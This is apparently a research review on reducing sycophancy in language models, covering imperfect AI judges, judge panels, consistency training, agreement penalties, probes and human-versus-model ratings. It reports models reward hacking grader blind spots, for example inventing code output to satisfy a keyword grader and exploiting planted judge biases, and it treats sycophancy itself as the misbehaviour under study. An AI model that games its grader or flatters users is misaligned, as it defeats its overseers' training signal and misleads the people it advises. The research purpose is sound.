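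Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately built such blind spots. They trained models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% under a clean grader, but stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, while with "python" it wrote something resembling code and made up the output.

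Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how often the model already showed the rewarded behavior and whether that behavior tended to go with right answers. Rare behaviors that went with wrong answers disappeared during training and did no harm. A low error rate in the grader did not guarantee a good outcome. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models.

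Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage. When the grader rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic still improved.

For sycophancy, this suggests that a judge's blind spot does the most harm when it covers a kind of flattery the model already writes often, which probably includes calmly validating a user's side in a quarrel. If the judge wrongly flags warm, supportive replies, training could also teach the model to drop the warmth, much as the Qwen model dropped English.

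Both sets of experiments used tasks with right answers. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used medical, legal and financial questions, which are closer to ordinary advice, and had judges grade the answers against written criteria. Training with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, as the judge produced on average 95% of the improvement produced by the best judge in each setting. Grading a thousand tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, which they used only to evaluate the results. They chose Gemma after seeing how the training runs ended, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse.

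Some imperfect judges made the models they trained worse. The weakest judge pushed a small Qwen model well below its starting score. A larger Qwen model that graded its own replies also ended up below its starting score, although it agreed with the reference judges about as well as Gemma did (0.76 for both on the hard medical questions, where 1 is perfect). The experiment did not establish why, but one possible explanation is that the judge and the policy shared the same errors.

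Rubric judges can also be exploited. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Wang and colleagues planted eight biases in such judges. The models in training learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's errors on the policy's own replies at the start and end of training, which would expose the collapsing hit rate in the example.

### Why repeated scoring adds little

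The easiest way to improve a judge is to ask it several times and take a vote. Voting removes errors that vary from call to call, but training already averages those out. Voting doesn't remove recurring errors, which seem to make up most of the judge's errors.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models judge the same pairs of replies repeatedly, with enough randomness for their answers to vary. The correlation between a judge's errors on separate calls was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

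A judge can be very consistent and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers three times each. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers and the other for 92%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human rating, while pairs of human raters had a correlation of 0.97 with each other. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that high consistency often hid a strong preference for replies in a particular position.

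Real judges may therefore be closer to the right-hand column of the table than to the one beside it. How close depends on whether the policy can learn a pattern in their repeated mistakes, which these studies did not test.

### Judge panels

Panels of judges help only a little because different models share many errors. Mixing models does make the judges somewhat more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36–0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel of nine. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or estimating each judge's error pattern, recovered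 at most 11% of what the panel lost to shared errors.

Those tests used questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Gupta and Joshi report that a method designed for correlated judges beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but none of the studies they reviewed had used it in reinforcement learning.

A weak check can be valuable when it works differently from the others. Liao and colleagues, also in that survey, had models vote on answers to math problems and gave more weight to answers that passed a software check. Only 25–39% of the answers that the check approved were right, yet the weighted vote trained better models than a plain majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers that failed the check made the results worse. It is less obvious what check could serve the same purpose for personal disputes, such as a quarrel between sisters.

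### Comparing replies directly

GRPO and DPO both compare replies to the same prompt. A judge that can tell which conversations went well overall may still rank those replies poorly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score replies to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores correlated with reference ratings at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt, and two replies often got the same score.

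On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two replies directly instead of scoring them separately cut ties from 60% to 4%. Picking the reply it preferred achieved 61% of the possible improvement over picking at random, up from 21% with separate scores. Landesberg notes that 500 easy pairs inflated both figures and that the gains were less dependable when choosing among four replies. Still, a judge might give both a supportive and a validating reply to the concert-goer 80 out of 100, but notice when comparing them that only one mentions the lost shift.

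Comparisons have problems too. The judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) picked winners between replies they had scored almost equally, and often picked a different winner when asked again. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two replies changed 32% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 12–15% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. Developers can deal with this order effect by shuffling the replies. The judge still favors one position, but each reply appears there equally often, so the systematic error becomes a random one that training can average out.

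### Splitting sycophancy into smaller questions

Even people find it hard to tell whether a reply is sycophantic, and a judge may do better with several narrower questions. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) wrote ten rules for conversations in which a user keeps pressing the model. Seven concern sycophancy, for example whether the model weighs evidence fairly, keeps praise and blame in proportion, and changes its position only for good reasons. The other three concern support, for example whether the model acknowledges what the user shared.

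Under these rules, the validating reply to the concert-goer fails on evidence and blame, the cold reply fails because it doesn't acknowledge the user's distress, and the supportive reply passes. A reward that covered both groups of rules would therefore not favor cold replies. However, Pulipaka and colleagues built the rules to test models, and their judge gives an overall score before it lists the broken rules.

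Some evidence suggests that language models can make social judgments reliably when the questions are narrow. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a model answered yes/no questions about which considerations came up in conversations, and it agreed with human raters more often than the raters agreed with one another. Broad traits can be much harder to judge. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model and human ratings of individual replies correlated at only 0.14 for deference, compared with 0.60 for guardedness. But models sometimes make broad judgments well. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), preferences derived from a judge's scores matched the human majority on 81.3% of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues, with a kappa of 0.64.

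The grading scale also affects how often judges agree with people. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that agreement was about 20 percentage points higher when judges graded research reports on a yes/no scale than on a three-level one. Part of that gain is automatic, since fewer options leave less room to disagree.

The content of the questions probably matters more. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), judges reviewed technical reports, some with deliberate flaws. When asked only for a verdict, Claude Sonnet passed every report that left out a finding, because its instructions didn't mention completeness. When given six checks written by hand, the judge caught every flaw and passed about 96% of the correct reports, whether the checks came as a list or as a paragraph. A judge that seems blind to a flaw may therefore just not have been told to look for it. But someone still had to know what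 to ask, and a model-generated checklist was so strict that at most 4.2% of the correct reports passed.

Developers also can't rely on judges' disagreements to show them which criteria need fixing. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the criteria on which five recent judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more (by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and casual dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. This procedure cannot find a criterion that all five judges misread in the same way.

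If no rubric or panel removes a blind spot, developers can mix in some trusted grades. Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect grader at regular intervals. Using it on every tenth step was enough when accuracy would otherwise have stalled, but it was needed on every second step to prevent collapse. For sycophancy, the trusted grades would have to come from carefully chosen people, and having them grade every second step would be expensive.

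### Learning more than the judge knows

Training may also do better than averaging a weak judge's grades. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned large models on labels from much smaller ones, and the large models regularly became more accurate than the small ones. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, adding a loss term that encouraged it to stick to its own confident answers, and it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on standard language tasks.

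The usual explanation is that the strong model learned the relevant concepts in its initial training, so the labels only have to indicate which concept to use. Suppose a weak judge labels thousands of replies as sycophantic or not and gets a third of them wrong at random. The strong model's concept of sycophancy will fit those labels better than any other simple rule, and the model may apply it more accurately than the judge did. But if the judge passes every calm reply, even the sycophantic ones, the rule "gushing replies are bad" will fit the labels better than the concept of sycophancy does, and the strong model can easily learn that rule instead.

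Burns and colleagues warned that imitating the supervisor's errors may be easier for future models, which will know human behavior well, than it was for the models they tested. Their results were also weakest on the task closest to recognizing sycophancy, predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer. On that task, simple fine-tuning closed only about 10% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels.

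Later theory made the role of imitation precise. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied numerical predictions under simplifying assumptions and proved that

strong model's error ≤ weak model's error − disagreement between the two

All three terms are average squared differences. A student that reproduces its teacher's labels perfectly has no disagreement with them, so it gains nothing.

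In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that strong models gained more from weak supervisors whose mistakes were less like their own. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. A developer hoping for the larger gain should therefore prefer a judge whose errors differ from the policy's, even if it is somewhat less accurate, which counts against the convenient choice of a smaller model from the same family.

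## The case for training that does not need sycophancy to be recognized

A grader has to recognize sycophancy only if nothing else shows which reply is worse. Suppose a developer writes a prompt in which the user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for confirmation. The developer knows the capital is Canberra, so training should discourage the reply that agrees, and no judge has to read either reply. On this view, developers don't need to find a better judge, because the label can come from how they built the example or from a simpler measurement, such as whether the model's verdict changes when the user's opinion does.

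### Building the label into the example

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, describe an early example of training against sycophancy without having to recognize it. They turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim, and trained Google's Flan-PaLM models to give the correct answer either way.

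They also removed every claim that a model got wrong when no user had given an opinion, because to a model that doesn't know whether a claim is true, the training examples would seem to agree and disagree with users at random. With this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 almost every time, even when the user endorsed them. Without it, the model behaved erratically. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, ended up always agreeing with the false sums. So the method works without a model that recognizes sycophancy, as long as the model being trained knows the answers.

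The training used only claims with right answers, but the models also repeated users' views 4.7–10.0% less often on questions of opinion. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, describe a narrower gain, with a 20% average fall on questions about language research and no improvement on politics or philosophy. Both descriptions could be right, since a 20% fall on one of three tests and no change on the other two would average about 7%.

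Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, built preference pairs from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with known answers. Each question yields two prompts, one in which the user suggests a wrong answer and asks if it's correct, and one in which the user has the right answer. The chosen reply corrects the wrong answer and agrees with the right one. Since half the pairs reward agreement, a model can't do well by always disagreeing. After DPO on 1,000 pairs, which took at most an hour on one GPU, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B.

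As a control, Pandey ran DPO on the same prompts but randomly swapped the chosen and rejected replies. This kept the amount of training the same but removed any consistent preference. The control was meant to help answer Pandey's main question, whether models detect an error even when they agree with it. It showed that DPO by itself barely changes the internal signals that separate true statements from false ones.

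The test used only 50 new questions, in the same wording as the training prompts. It shows that the training carries over to new facts, but it did not test new kinds of conversation. The training may not carry over to opinions, because Pandey found that the direction in the models' internal activity associated with agreeing with an opinion was nearly unrelated to the one for agreeing with a factual error (a cosine below 0.14, where 1 means the same direction). However, Wei and colleagues did see some transfer between the two kinds of agreement.

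### Comparing answers to paired prompts

Consistency training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in something that should not affect the answer, such as a hint about what the user believes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers the question without the hint, then learns to give the same answer when the hint is present. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model so that its internal activations on the prompt with the hint resemble those on the prompt without it.

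They also tried DPO with automatically built pairs. The chosen reply was what the model answered when the prompt had no hint, and the rejected reply was what it answered when the hint was included. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong answer a user had suggested.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
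| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

BCT helped every model, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within two points. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini considerably worse. Gemini may have got worse because it usually resisted the hint, so many of the "rejected" replies were as good as the chosen ones. Labels based on how the pair was made can also be wrong, and here they would be wrong most often for the least sycophantic model.

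Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, improved on BCT by training the model on replies it writes during training, instead of on a fixed set. The model sees the hint and writes a reply. A frozen copy, which sees the prompt without the hint, then works out how likely it would have been to write each piece of that reply. The penalty for each piece is

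ln(probability with the hint) − ln(probability without the hint)

If the model gives the user's preferred answer a probability of 60% and the copy gives it 10%, the penalty is ln 6, or about 1.8. Across three models, the new method reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on fixed replies reduced it to 11.2%. Training on fixed replies also damaged other abilities, in one case lowering a mathematics test score by 28 points, and the new method largely avoided this damage.

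Consistency training teaches a model to respond as it would without the hint, but that response may itself be sycophantic. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) made models sycophantic by training them to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. On average, ACT raised this sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0, though BCT lowered it in about a third of runs. Africa and Mani say their results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues because their own models often gave sycophantic replies even to prompts without hints. In Llama models that had already been through ordinary instruction training, the average effect of consistency training was close to zero.

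Consistency training can also make models less responsive to users who are right. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four consistency methods on two small models that answered multiple-choice questions. Hints that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints that named a wrong one. Ignoring a bare "I think it's B" may be acceptable, but it lowers accuracy when the user knows more than the model. Using the answer key to choose better training targets for BCT mostly weakened BCT's effect on right and wrong hints alike.

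The position of the hint also mattered. The training hints came before the question, and ACT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow a wrong hint at the end of the prompt, where the concert-goer's "But she's overreacting, right?" appears. Putting training hints in several positions made BCT work for hints at the end too, but did not teach the models when to trust a hint. For teaching that, Gupta and colleagues point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who used hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers. Their models still benefited from correct hints, but the method needs an answer key.

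A falling rate of changed answers can also mislead. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this rate depends on both how far a user's claim moves a model and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. A model could change its answers less often just because it has become more confident, even though users still influence it as much as before.

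### Penalizing agreement

Detecting agreement is easier than detecting sycophancy. A judge that can't tell support from validation may still be able to tell whether a reply says the sister is overreacting. Shapira and colleagues propose deducting points for agreement on prompts where the user's belief is false, and work out the smallest deduction that stops training from making the model more sycophantic.

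Each reply has a weight of e^(β × reward), as before, with β as the strength of training. For a given prompt, the deduction for agreeing is

(1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing replies / average weight of correcting replies)

or zero if that is negative. The averages are over the base model's replies. In the earlier example, where β was 2 and sycophantic replies had an advantage of 0.5 points, the average weights are 2.72 and 1. The deduction is ½ × ln 2.72 = 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage, so sycophancy stays at 50% instead of rising to 73%.

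The right deduction depends on how hard the developer trains. In the earlier case, every agreeing reply earns 1 point, one correcting reply in ten earns 5, and the other correcting replies earn 0. Light training, with β = 0.1, needs a deduction of about 0.37. Harder training, with β = 2, needs none, because the corrections that earn 5 points already outweigh the agreeing replies.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this deduction produces the policy closest, in KL divergence, to what training would have produced without it, among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the base model does. The correction therefore disturbs the other effects of training as little as possible. But it only prevents an increase in agreement, so a base model that already validates half of users' false beliefs can go on doing so.

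A larger deduction would reduce sycophancy below the base model's level, but if it also applied when the user is right, it could make the model agree with correct users less often. Suppose the base model agrees with 90% of correct users, agreement again has an advantage of 0.5 points, and β is 2. A deduction of 1.5 points for all agreement would cut sycophancy on false beliefs from 50% to 12%, but it would also cut agreement with correct users from 90% to 55%, unless the rest of the reward gave enough points for accuracy to make up for it.

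Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting the deduction to false beliefs, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. Setting a separate deduction for every prompt would be impractical, so they derive a version with one deduction for all such prompts, which prevents an increase on average. They did not test the correction in training. They also warn that real agreement detectors make mistakes, since a reply can endorse a view through what it leaves out, and that training may exploit those mistakes. For example, "Give her time to calm down" endorses the concert-goer's side without openly agreeing.

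### Scores from a model's internal activity

A reward model may carry information about sycophancy that its score doesn't use. Papadatos and Freedman tried to extract it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and outputs a score. They trained the probe on labeled sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies and then changed the reward to

new reward = original reward − λ × probe score

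They chose λ so that the probe's part of the reward varied about three quarters as much between replies as the original reward did.

Papadatos and Freedman tested the new reward by asking a model for feedback on 300 poems, telling it in some prompts that the user liked the poem and in others that the user disliked it. A model that isn't sycophantic should be about equally positive in both cases. When they used the original reward to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the gap in positivity grew as the number of replies increased, but with the new reward it shrank.

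This method removes the prompted judge, but its probe still has to learn to recognize sycophancy from labeled examples, and it can miss kinds of sycophancy that those examples leave out. Papadatos and Freedman also note that probes can be brittle and that the reward models for many leading models are not public.

More recent work has a model produce the labeled examples. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model write a neutral reply, then rewrite it three times to be increasingly sycophantic and three times in the opposite direction. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, and kept the features that grew steadily stronger along this scale. Classifiers using these features matched or beat prompted judges at sorting replies into sycophantic, neutral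 and rejecting. Adjusting the features while Llama 3.1 8B was writing reduced its sycophancy more than instructions or earlier steering methods did.

Each example's label comes from the instruction used to write it, so the model has to know how to write sycophantically, which may be easier than spotting sycophancy in someone else's reply. But a judge found that even the replies meant to be neutral leaned toward sycophancy. If a model's neutral replies already flatter, examples made this way will set the baseline too high. Bohacek and colleagues also adjusted the model as it wrote and did not train it against the scores. Training against the scores could teach a model to flatter in ways the features miss.

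### Advice without an answer key

The quarrel with the sister is the hardest test of these methods. Nobody can build quiz-style pairs for it, because there is no correct answer to look up. A crowd's verdict could serve as the answer, but then the method would again depend on people recognizing sycophancy. The agreement penalty has the same problem. A judge could easily detect "she's overreacting" in a reply, but a developer who penalized all such agreement would also penalize a reply telling the user who was on the way to hospital that they did nothing wrong.

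Probes can score a reply without an answer key, but it's unclear whether they would work here. Bohacek and colleagues used ELEPHANT to test steering but left out its moral dimension, because their data contained no conflicts in which the model could take the user's side.

Paired prompts adapt best to this case. One option is to attribute the story to someone else. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) has a model rewrite first-person posts about personal conflicts so that the user becomes "Person A", keeping every material fact and ending with a question about whether Person A acted wrongly. Another model then compares the replies to the two versions. It is told to check only whether both assign fault for the act in the same way and to ignore a more sympathetic opening, so the supportive reply's "It's painful when your sister won't pick up" would not count against it. This question is much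 narrower than whether a reply is sycophantic, so a judge that confuses warmth with flattery is less likely to make a mistake.

The other option is to tell the story from the sister's side, as in ELEPHANT's moral test. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) ran that test on a model with different personas. With the ordinary persona, the model cleared both sides in 24.6% of conflicts. This fell to 19.4% with an objective persona and rose to 62.7% with a strongly sycophantic one, so the measure can pick up deliberate sycophancy. The score doesn't depend on forum users' existing verdicts about who was right, because it only counts how often the model clears both sides.

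When training on these measures, it would be better to reward only a matching verdict than to use BCT, which trains the model to copy the whole reply. A reply about Person A doesn't need to comfort anyone, so a model trained to give the concert-goer the same words would lose the warmth along with the bias. One method that Gupta and colleagues tested does something similar for multiple-choice questions. It rewards the model for choosing the user's suggested answer about as often with the hint as without it, and doesn't constrain the rest of the reply. For advice, a model would first have to extract the verdict from each reply.

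Each kind of pair also misses some failures. A model that excuses everyone can pass by giving the same verdict on the user and on Person A. Telling the story from the other side reveals this, but a model that blames whoever is asking gets a perfect score there because it never clears both sides. Using both tests closes some of these gaps, but neither can recover a fact that the user left out. If the concert-goer hadn't mentioned the sister's missed shift, the version about Person A would omit it too.

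Removing an opinion from a personal message can also change the evidence. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user writes that everyone at a meeting disliked their idea and asks not to be given fake reassurance. The neutral version mentions only that people were quiet. A model could reasonably answer the two differently, because silence doesn't necessarily mean that people disliked the idea. Li and colleagues therefore warn that such variants do not by themselves show that a reply moved toward the user or became less rigorous.

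*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models on personal advice using the perspectives of the people affected by a conflict, and reduced sycophancy relative to its chosen targets. It reports both sycophancy and excessive criticism because the two trade off, but does not settle what the best reply to a user would be.

Paired prompts don't solve this problem, because the cold reply to the concert-goer gives the same verdict as the supportive one and would earn the same reward. When Pulipaka and colleagues told eight models to be factual, the share of conversations that failed only for sycophancy fell from 43.7% to 9.1%, but the share that failed only for lack of appropriate support rose from 4.3% to 16.9%. A developer who rewarded matching verdicts would need a separate reward for support to avoid the same loss of support.

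## How well do models recognize sycophancy?

Recent models can recognize some sycophancy, so the title question's assumption that they cannot is only partly true. They reliably recognize obvious flattery, and with detailed instructions some score whole conversations about as consistently as people do. They are worse at recognizing replies that politely give in to the user. In one tutoring test, two leading models judged the same replies under the same instructions, and one flagged five times as many as the other.

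### Flattery written to order

The easiest distinction to test is between replies that a model wrote under opposite instructions. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for rating chatbots in conversations that have no right answer. In three studies, 877 people each read one conversation and rated the chatbot in it. Rehani and colleagues started with 30 statements based on dictionary definitions and earlier research, and kept eight. Three concern uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint, three concern obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery, and two concern excitement about the conversation. They dropped the statements about sincerity because ratings of these did not vary consistently with the rest, although two of the five dictionaries they consulted define sycophancy as insincere.

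In the later studies, the conversations came from chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Three widely used language models applied the questionnaire to similar conversations and gave the flattering chatbots higher scores for agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

This is a weak test. Two of the eight statements are about whether the chatbot disagreed with the user or questioned their assumptions, which the challenging chatbots were told to do, so a judge that treated all disagreement as honesty would pass. The questionnaire also treats enthusiasm as a sign of sycophancy, so the cold reply to the concert-goer would score better than a lively but honest one. People had a similar difficulty, since Rehani and colleagues found that ratings of sycophancy were consistently linked with ratings of empathy.

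Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, used a finer scale. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies to conflicts at work and in private life at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. The affirmative reply, which is mildly warm and gives the user limited validation, is the closest of the five to a supportive reply. Three experts checked that the levels were distinguishable. Then 1,003 people rated the replies on six statements, including that the assistant over-validated their perspective and that it would have agreed even if they were clearly in the wrong.

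People's ratings of sycophancy rose with the level of sycophancy in the replies, especially sharply from affirmative to sycophantic replies. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or affirmative replies and fell once replies became sycophantic. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, but for personal relationship conflicts it rose again with the most extreme flattery.

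Four models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 and Doubao Seed 1.8) rated the same replies 100 times each, without seeing examples or knowing the intended levels. Their average scores also rose from level to level and clearly separated the sycophantic replies from the milder ones, although the models used the scale somewhat differently from people. These averages don't show how often a model misjudges a single reply.

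The models' answers to the six statements were almost interchangeable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a set of questions correlate and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.99 for every model and 0.94 for people. Yu and Rau take this as a sign of reliability. It may also mean that a model forms one overall impression and repeats it six times, in which case using six statements adds little to using one.

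A bigger problem is that tone and substance changed together. Yu and Rau define sycophantic replies as strongly approving and full of praise, and hyper-sycophantic ones as effusive and deferential, so a judge could rank the replies correctly by tone alone. The validating reply to the concert-goer takes the user's side completely but contains no praise. It therefore doesn't fit any of the five levels, and a judge that did well on them might still miss it.

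Yu and Rau also tried the questionnaire on replies that no one had designed to be sycophantic. Ten models each wrote five replies to each of 20 real conflicts, half from workplaces and half from a Reddit forum for complaints, and the same ten models rated all 1,000 replies. They rated the replies of GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 as the most sycophantic, with averages above 4.3 out of 7, and the replies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the least. They also rated replies about personal conflicts as more sycophantic than replies about work. No people rated these replies, so the ranking could reflect biases that the ten models share. Yu and Rau recommend checking such ratings against human ratings or using several models as raters.

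### Judges compared with people

Human raters often disagree about sycophancy, so a judge's agreement with them is hard to interpret without knowing how well they agree with one another. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports both. In its experiment, 1,510 people faced economic choices, such as how much money to invest or give to a stranger, and discussed some of them with a chatbot after saying which way they were leaning. Claude Sonnet 4 read the transcripts and answered three kinds of question about the chatbot. Four research assistants answered the same questions about 160 of the transcripts.

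| Question | Model and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot raise this argument? (same answer) | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| How flattering was it, from 1 to 9? (correlation) | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| How much did it agree with the user, from 1 to 9? (correlation) | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The question about arguments gives the most impressive result, but it doesn't require the model to recognize sycophancy. The researchers measured sycophancy afterwards, by calculating how much more likely the chatbot was to raise an argument that favored the user's leaning. The difference was 29 percentage points, and 59 when the chatbot had instructions to make users feel confident in their leaning. The higher agreement in the first row would be expected if the model identified arguments correctly 93% of the time, people did so 84% of the time, and their errors were unrelated.

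The flattery ratings are closer to the question here, and on these the model agreed with people better than people agreed with one another. But a correlation of 0.45 is modest, and the human ratings were so inconsistent that they made an easy standard to beat. More surprisingly, the model matched people less well on agreement than on flattery, even though a penalty for agreement assumes that agreement is easier to detect than sycophancy. The difference between 0.30 and 0.42 could be due to chance, and a scale from 1 to 9 is harder to use consistently than a yes or no. Still, a developer shouldn't assume without checking that a model can measure agreement accurately.

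Pulipaka and colleagues give their judge a harder task in FIGS, the benchmark whose ten rules separate sycophancy from lack of support. FIGS has 500 scenarios in areas from family life to finance, with 390 aimed at sycophancy and 110 at support. A language model plays a user who writes five messages and adapts to the replies, for example by insisting, mentioning their experience or asking for reassurance. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, then reads the conversation and scores it separately for sycophancy and support, from 1 (a pass) to 4 (a severe failure).

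Under the instructions, the judge scores each response by imagining part of it removed. For sycophancy, the judge finds the sentence that most favors the user beyond what the evidence supports and imagines deleting it. The failure is mild if the recommendation would stay the same, and serious if the reader would reach a different conclusion. For support, the judge removes the words of warmth and apology and checks whether the rest still responds to what this user shared. For example, if the user described a specific fear of demotion, "That sounds really tough" followed by a generic plan is a mild failure.

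Three people scored about 50 conversations in the same way. The table gives agreement as weighted kappa, a measure for ordered scales in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

| Comparison | Sycophancy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| One annotator against the others | 0.57–0.71 | 0.59–0.73 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash against the panel | 0.75 | 0.70 |
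| Gemini 3.8 Flash against the panel | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, new conversations | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, new conversations | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The judges' advantage over people is smaller than the first row suggests, because the judges were compared with the median of three people's scores for each conversation, which is less erratic than one person's score. Comparing each annotator with the others is fairer. In that comparison, both judges did better than the people on sycophancy and about as well on support.

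Both judges agreed less with people on new conversations, which only one person had labeled. That person's inconsistency may explain part of the drop. The judges' instructions may also have suited the first set of conversations better, since Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned the wording for these two models. They warn that other models may agree less with people when given the same instructions. The results therefore show how well a model can judge sycophancy with a carefully developed rubric, and a developer who simply asks a model whether a reply is sycophantic should expect less agreement with people.

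GLM also agreed with the human panel about which rules a chatbot had broken at least as often as two people agreed with each other. It agreed with the panel in 90% of conversations on whether the chatbot had abandoned a sound position under pressure, while two people agreed in 76%. People agreed least often, at 66%, on whether a reply had represented the user's experience accurately. GLM agreed with the panel on this question in 82% of cases, but Gemini did in only 66%.

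Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight chatbots under ordinary instructions, and they failed between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios. Four of the chatbots were also tested with a prompt asking for independent judgment and proportionate warmth. Their sycophancy failures fell by about half or more (from 64% to 25% for Gemini), and they failed at most 2% of the support scenarios. A judge that mistook warmth for sycophancy would probably not have produced this pattern. But Pulipaka and colleagues had adjusted the prompt by hand to do well on their own rubric, so this is not an independent check.

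Under the rubric, a chatbot can score no worse than 2 for taking the user's side in conversation if it doesn't put that view into an email or other text for someone else. A reply that validates the user in a quarrel like the one with the sister would therefore probably count as only a mild failure. In training, a reward based on these scores would discourage that reply less than a flattering message drafted for a third party, even if the judge recognized both perfectly.

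### Supportive and validating replies side by side

Pulipaka and colleagues used 50 prompts from ELEPHANT to test whether a judge can separate support from validation, which its overall agreement with people doesn't show. For each prompt, GPT-5.6-Luna wrote two replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but different conclusions. One reached the conclusion that the evidence supported, and the other endorsed the user regardless of the evidence.

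In one example, parents won't let grandparents who refused flu shots hold their newborn, but give priority to relatives who tried to get vaccinated and failed. The supportive reply calls vaccination a reasonable condition but objects to rewarding relatives for trying. It suggests applying one rule to everyone. The endorsing reply calls the user "an incredible parent" and the grandparents selfish.

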